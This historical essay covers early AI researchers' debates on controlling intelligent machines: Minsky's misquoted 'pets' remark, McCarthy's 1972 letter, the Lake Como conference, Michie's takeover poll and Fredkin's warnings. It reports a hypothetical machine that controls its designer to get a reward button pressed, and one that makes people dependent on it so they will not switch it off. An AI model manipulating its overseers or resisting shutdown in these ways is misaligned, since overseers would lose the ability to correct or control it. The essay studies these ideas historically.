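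In the 1997 interview, Minsky recalled that he had really believed in "realism", meaning McCarthy's estimate that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. That memory is less convincing, because the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky using that estimate dates from 1981, and expecting success within a generation is much more optimistic than allowing four centuries.

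The rest of the Life article most closely matches the end of Minsky's 1966 Scientific American article on artificial intelligence. There he argued that a program could improve itself substantially if it had a model of its own problem-solving and could recognize improvements. Existing programs could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. But once a program had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin. He said it was hard to tell how close that threshold was.

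Minsky accepted that a reasonable person could doubt whether machines would ever be intelligent, but he thought it unreasonable to expect them to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. He wrote that "whether or not we could retain some sort of control of the machines", the presence of intellectually superior beings would utterly change what people did and hoped for.

Four years before the Life article, Minsky had publicly predicted superhuman machines and rapid self-improvement, and had left open whether people would keep control. But he did not treat control as the main issue. He raised it in a subordinate clause and qualified it with "assuming that we would want to", which someone who feared losing control above everything else would be unlikely to add. Those words are closer to Quillian's attitude than to the alarm in Life.

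Minsky sounded more concerned when he spoke to McCorduck in the 1970s. He was answering people who thought researchers should work on poverty and famine instead of AI. He said a certain number of people should be worrying about whether AI would be "a huge disaster some day" or one of the best events in the universe. He also argued that someone who prepared in advance might be the only person who could help when the disaster came. McCorduck was friendly to the field and critical of Darrach, so she had little reason to make Minsky sound more alarming than he was.

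These statements support only some of the views in the Life article. Minsky expected superhuman machines, thought they might improve themselves quickly, and regarded disaster as a real possibility. He did not put his name to the date of three to eight years, or to a rise from average to genius in a few months. The statements also don't include the argument about the off switch or mention warnings to the Pentagon. The remark about pets fits what he believed, since people living among superior beings they could not control would depend on those beings' goodwill. He may well have said it, perhaps as a joke. But the only evidence is an article whose author probably invented at least one scene, so it is safest to write that Life attributed the remark to him.

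### What became of the remark

Later writers made the remark even less reliable. In a 2001 article on AI's failed promises, American Heritage quoted the sentence from Minsky's 1967 textbook about solving the problem within a generation, then reported that he was "cocky enough to add" that "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets."

This version dates the remark three years earlier, adds a deadline and reverses its meaning. In Life, Minsky says that if computers took control, people might be kept as pets if they were lucky, while in American Heritage he predicts flatly that people won't even be kept as pets. American Heritage gave no source for the line but placed it after a genuine quotation, which made it look equally well documented. The magazine also used the line as an example of overconfidence about progress, whereas Darrach had presented the remark as a warning.

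Others quote the remark accurately but out of context. *This week in The History of AI*, a post on the AIWS website, calls the robot "Shakey the Dog" and puts the pets remark directly after Minsky's forecast of human-level machines. In Life, the two passages are several pages apart, separated by the argument about dependence, self-improving machines and the off switch.

Editors have also made Minsky's genuine words starker. In 2016 the magazine that had published his 1966 article reprinted part of its ending under the title *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. The editors skipped from the "rapid evolutionary process" to the question of control, leaving out, among other sentences, Minsky's admission that it was hard to say how close the threshold was.

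## McCarthy and Fredkin on whether the control problem could wait

John McCarthy's views on controlling intelligent machines are better documented than Minsky's because he wrote them down. On 21 April 1972 he sent Donald Michie a letter setting out, in eleven numbered points, what he would say at a conference on the social effects of AI that Michie was organizing in Italy. McCarthy thought policy on superhuman machines could wait until people knew more about how to build them. His friend Edward Fredkin thought that by then it would be too late.

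### McCarthy's letter

McCarthy thought it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than humans "in every way". He did not know whether it would take five years or five hundred, because researchers had most likely not even identified the fundamental problems, and solving them might take a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's. Minsky later credited him with a similar estimate, "four to four hundred years", so Minsky seems to have remembered McCarthy's view correctly, even if he had not shared it at the time.

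McCarthy did not expect machines to stay at the human level for long. He thought it unlikely that robots would live alongside people as equals, as they do in science fiction, because a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers. In a draft article two years later, he explained that the extra speed and memory would be enough. Unlike Good's intelligence explosion, this does not require machines to design better machines.

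He still thought a takeover unlikely. He argued that people want freedom and power because evolution gave them complicated motives, and that machines would have such motives only if programmers made a deliberate effort to simulate them. He thought it would be easier and better to program machines to tell people how to achieve their goals within set constraints. People would decide what to do, and safeguards would ensure that they understood the consequences before they acted on a computer's advice. He expected AI to help them foresee those consequences much better than they could in 1972.

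This partly answers Wiener. If the owner of the bottle factory had asked his machine for a plan and a forecast instead of letting it run the factory, he could have seen that bottles would go unsold before he made any. But he would have needed time to study the forecast, and a competitor who let a machine act on its own would have moved faster. McCarthy did not say what would keep people from letting machines make the decisions to save time.

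McCarthy wanted researchers to understand intelligence first and then write programs based on that understanding. He saw more risk in building a system that improved itself in ways no human understood, and he warned that this might be dangerous without precautions. He pointed out that a machine programmed to induce its designer to press a reward button might find it easier to do this "by controlling him than by catering to his whims". He added that existing efforts of this kind were too primitive to be dangerous.

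In this example, the designer means the button to signal good work, but the machine's aim is to get the button pressed. While the machine is weak, good work may be the only way to do that. Once it can deceive or threaten the designer, it has other ways, and it may stop being helpful even though its aim has not changed.

The example weakens McCarthy's argument about motives. The machine has no human desire for power and controls its designer only because control gets the button pressed. Samuel had assured Wiener that a machine's intentions come from its programmer, which is true here too but does not protect the programmer. McCarthy applied the warning only to systems that nobody understands, but someone who understood every line of a program could give it a goal best achieved by controlling people. The constraints McCarthy mentioned would prevent this only if the programmer thought of all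 the right ones.

One of McCarthy's two reasons for leaving policy until later was that people would know much more about the effects of different policies by the time they understood AI well enough to produce it. In the 1974 draft he compared planning any earlier to writing a recipe for rabbit stew without knowing how to catch rabbits. This argument is reasonable if the machines may be five hundred years away, since rules written for an unknown technology will probably be wrong. It is less reassuring if they may be five years away and will overtake people one computer generation later.

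McCarthy's other reason was that people could ask an intelligent system what would follow from the various policies on its use. He wrote that this would be one of the first questions to put to it. Good had made a similar suggestion in 1965, and both have the same weakness, since people would already have to trust the machine to rely on its answer.

McCarthy called AI's effect on human motivation the largest unknown. He wondered whether people with complete knowledge of the universe would still want to do anything, such as settle the galaxy. He didn't think scientists should refuse AI's help yet, as mountaineers refuse to reach a summit by helicopter. If science had to become a game, he said, it was "better later than sooner", because humanity had too many urgent problems to give up any method that might help.

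He expected AI based on existing knowledge to affect society less than "the home console" and the information systems connected to it, which was a good forecast of the home computer and the internet. He ended by telling Michie that he doubted the conference would be useful and that they might just waste each other's time.

### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

The conference took place anyway, hosted by the Rockefeller Foundation at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como from 11 to 15 June 1972. Powell (2023) gives the fullest account in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, based on the papers of Michie and the foundation. Of the ten men who took part, nine worked in computing, at universities or companies such as IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi. The tenth, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, was a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject. William Olson, who ran the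 villa, wrote that the group had badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers as well as "computerologists".

McCarthy was one of the ten. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and historian of AI, wrote in a 2016 book that he had refused to join the others because it was too soon to speculate. Powell corrects this using the foundation's records, which list him as an expert speaker, though she wrongly places him at MIT instead of Stanford. The story may have arisen from his letter, in which he doubted that the meeting was worthwhile. Powell still attributes the phrase "too early to speculate" to him, citing the same page on which Boden gets his attendance wrong. The letter is better evidence of his view, because in it he speculated freely and wanted to postpone policy instead.

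Michie, who had spent almost two years arranging the meeting, chose the background reading. He included Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine and a new article by Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who argued that people should not rely on computer experts to protect them from computers. He left out Wiener's 1960 article, which dealt more directly with control than most of what he chose.

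Cordell Green of Stanford wrote an outline of the topics. It included:

- people losing freedom as they transferred decisions to machines;
- people losing control because they could not understand complex systems;
- automatic networks that ran cities and disregarded human values;
- computer aids for "political megalomaniacs";
- tyranny in democracies, through better techniques of detection, persuasion and coercion;
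- "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

The group could not agree whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with intelligent computers into "mixed societies," so Green listed that possibility separately.

Michie (1973) described the danger from city networks more fully the following February in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article in Nature. He expected ordinary computing to link the systems that run telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banks and hospitals. Later these networks would probably gain the ability to plan and make decisions, using methods from AI research on robots for space and the oceans. City dwellers might then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. No machine in this account is superhuman or has desires of its own. The account resembles the passage on growing dependence in the Life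 article, but this time a leading researcher put his own name to it.

The group's remedies were mostly technical. To address the loss of control, they proposed research on "program-understanding programs", which would analyze other programs and report what they did. Michie's article added procedures for auditing programs, and programs that would teach people to use intelligent systems. This was a sensible response to Wiener's worry that operators could not tell what their machines were doing, although someone would also have to check the program-understanding programs. Against megalomaniacs, the group considered having the state monitor and control access to large databases, which would do little good if a megalomaniac ran the state.

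The participants did not propose to limit or redirect their own research. In a signed joint conclusion, they acknowledged that computing and automation were already having increasingly important social consequences, but they called for no action and said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

Powell calls the claim that it was too early "disingenuous" and attributes it to threats to the researchers' funding and to their faith in their own research. Michie's funding was under threat. The mathematician James Lighthill was reviewing British AI research for the body that funded it, and was about to recommend moving money away from robot research, which Michie did in Edinburgh. In April 1971 Michie had described the conference entirely in terms of threats, such as unemployment and military dangers. By the time it met, the agenda also covered benefits, and the conference's title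 had changed from the "social responsibility" of researchers to the "social implications" of their research.

The change of agenda is suggestive, but Powell says only that the Lighthill report might have influenced it. Michie's later behavior also makes it seem unlikely that he was using delay as an excuse. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour told him that the other participants showed little support for it. He then tried to arrange further meetings in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, this time inviting a historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams, but each attempt failed for lack of money and participants.

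Faith in the research better explains McCarthy's position. His letter does not mention funding, and he gave Michie the same reasons for waiting in private that he later gave in an article for general readers, so he seems to have meant them. Powell is more convincing when she objects that he was confident about what future machines would do for people while saying that people knew too little to make policy.

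### Michie's poll

At the villa, Michie gave the participants a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. It asked when machines would reach adult human intelligence and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over". He put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to AI, and published the results in his Nature article. Of those who answered the takeover question, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Most respondents thought success in AI would enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

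Michie published only a graph of the estimates for when human-level machines would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the respondents divided roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Most respondents therefore expected such machines no earlier than the 1990s, and many expected them well into the twenty-first century, but close to half of those who answered still saw a substantial risk or worse when the machines arrived.

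The poll can't support much more than that, because Michie did not say how he chose the 67 people or how many skipped the question about takeover. "Substantial" could mean a chance of one in twenty to one person and one in two to another. The question also gave no date, and Michie did not report whether the people who expected machines soonest were the most worried. He acknowledged that he was only sampling subjective opinion. Even so, the poll is the best evidence of what the wider field thought, and it shows that the possibility of losing control was familiar to AI researchers in 1972.

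### Fredkin's case against waiting

When McCarthy wrote to Michie, Fredkin was director of Project MAC at MIT. He had dropped out of college, become a fighter pilot and learned to program in the Air Force, according to Stephen Wolfram's memoir of him, *Programmer of the Universe*. Fredkin then founded a company that built machines for reading data off film, and brought in McCarthy and Minsky as board members and consultants. In 1963 he wrote a survey of timesharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, and ended it with a vision of AI taking over from humans.

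Fredkin was not troubled by the idea that machines would surpass people. Kurzweil (2001), in *Turing's Prophecy*, quotes him as saying there have been "three events of equal importance": the creation of the universe, the appearance of life and the appearance of artificial intelligence. He said that machines already dug and lifted better than people, and that intellectuals need not feel threatened when they met "the intellectual steam hammer". Kurzweil gives no date or source for these remarks, so they may not come from the 1970s.

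Fredkin made his argument about control in interviews with McCorduck for *Machines Who Think*. He asked her to imagine two intelligent machines, Sam and George, in conversation. A person knocks on Sam and asks what they are talking about. Before the person has finished the word "about", Sam has said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said. Sam can only answer, "Things in general." If machines think that much faster than people, a person can't follow or check their reasoning. McCarthy's safeguard of understanding the consequences before acting would then depend entirely on what the machine chose to explain.

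Fredkin also expected that machines with "independent goals" would eventually exist whatever people did, though he allowed that there might be a way to postpone this or even avoid it. He thought it would be very hard to keep a machine a million times smarter than oneself as a slave. Wiener had made the same argument about slaves, and McCarthy's point about motives is a good answer to it. But that point describes what a careful programmer would do, and Fredkin did not think a careful programmer would necessarily be the first to build such a machine.

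He based that on the price of hardware. He told McCorduck that five dollars now bought a better machine than five million dollars had bought twenty years earlier, which means the price had halved about once a year. Soon a newspaper boy would be able to save up for a computer powerful enough for AI. Some "mad genius", perhaps "a kid working by himself", might then build one in private, using other people's published work. Governments could not stop this by licensing computers. Fredkin said a ban might work only if the whole world suddenly made any use of electricity a capital offense.

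His reply to McCarthy followed from this. Asking an artificial intelligence what to do, he said, "presumes the good guys have it first", and they might not. In his 1974 draft, McCarthy listed among the fears that AI arouses the fear that evil people might use intelligent machines to conquer the world. But his closing observations on social consequences dealt with the motives of machines, not those of their owners.

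Fredkin did not think people could rely on pulling the plug either. A machine that smart could make sure nobody wanted to, "regardless of its real motives", by providing benefits such as cures for diseases. Darrach attributed to Minsky the argument that people cannot switch the machine off because they have come to depend on it. Fredkin added that a clever machine might create that dependence on purpose.

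Fredkin also expected very little warning. Once artificial intelligences started to get smart, he said, they would do in hours what had taken human society tens of thousands of years. If that happened at Stanford, he saw a danger that McCarthy's laboratory, the Stanford AI Lab, might take over the world, rather than the United States. McCarthy's plan requires a period in which people understand intelligent machines that have not yet surpassed them, and Fredkin thought this period might last less than a day.

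Fredkin told McCorduck that he couldn't persuade anyone else in the field to worry as he did. Colleagues got annoyed when he raised the subject. Some told him to wait until it was more obvious that AI was coming, and he also met the attitude that he was right but would do the world "a great disservice" by mentioning it. This is only his account, and he could be unreliable about the past. Wolfram concluded that Fredkin's story of running certain computer simulations in 1961 was almost certainly wrong. Still, his account is compatible with Michie's poll, since many researchers may have ticked "substantial" on a questionnaire but been unwilling to discuss the subject in public.

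Fredkin did not want to stop the research. He said that someone would do it anyway and that the Russians were already "working on it like crazy". He wanted researchers to face the danger openly and develop AI in whatever way promised to be best for society as a whole. In 1980 he offered a $100,000 prize for the first computer to beat the world chess champion, which the Deep Blue team won in 1997. He also thought society would need AI for protection, because if a mad scientist were building an AI in the mountains of Ecuador, only another AI could detect it.

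Fredkin's objection to McCarthy also applies to his own proposal. An AI that watches for dangerous AIs helps only if responsible people build it first, and they may detect a dangerous machine too late if it can surpass humanity in hours. Fredkin's real advantage over McCarthy was that he wanted people to start preparing before anyone knew how to build the machine, which gave them at least a chance of being first.

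### How the two positions have held up

McCarthy's case for waiting assumed that people would understand intelligence before they could produce it. Engineers have built neural networks before fully understanding them, partly by training them with rewards. That is much closer to the method he warned about than to the one he recommended. He was right that nobody in 1972 could have written detailed rules for such systems. But as Powell points out, methods the group had not considered led to several of the harms it discussed at Villa Serbelloni, including cut-throat competition and programs that people cannot understand. People could foresee some of the problems without knowing how the machines would work.

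Fredkin was right that computing would become extremely cheap, and people can now run useful AI models at home. But training the strongest models takes far more computing power than any individual can afford, and they come from a few large companies rather than a lone genius. Fredkin had told McCorduck that the need for big, government-funded laboratories was "only a temporary phase". Private companies now supply most of the money, but the leading laboratories are bigger than ever.
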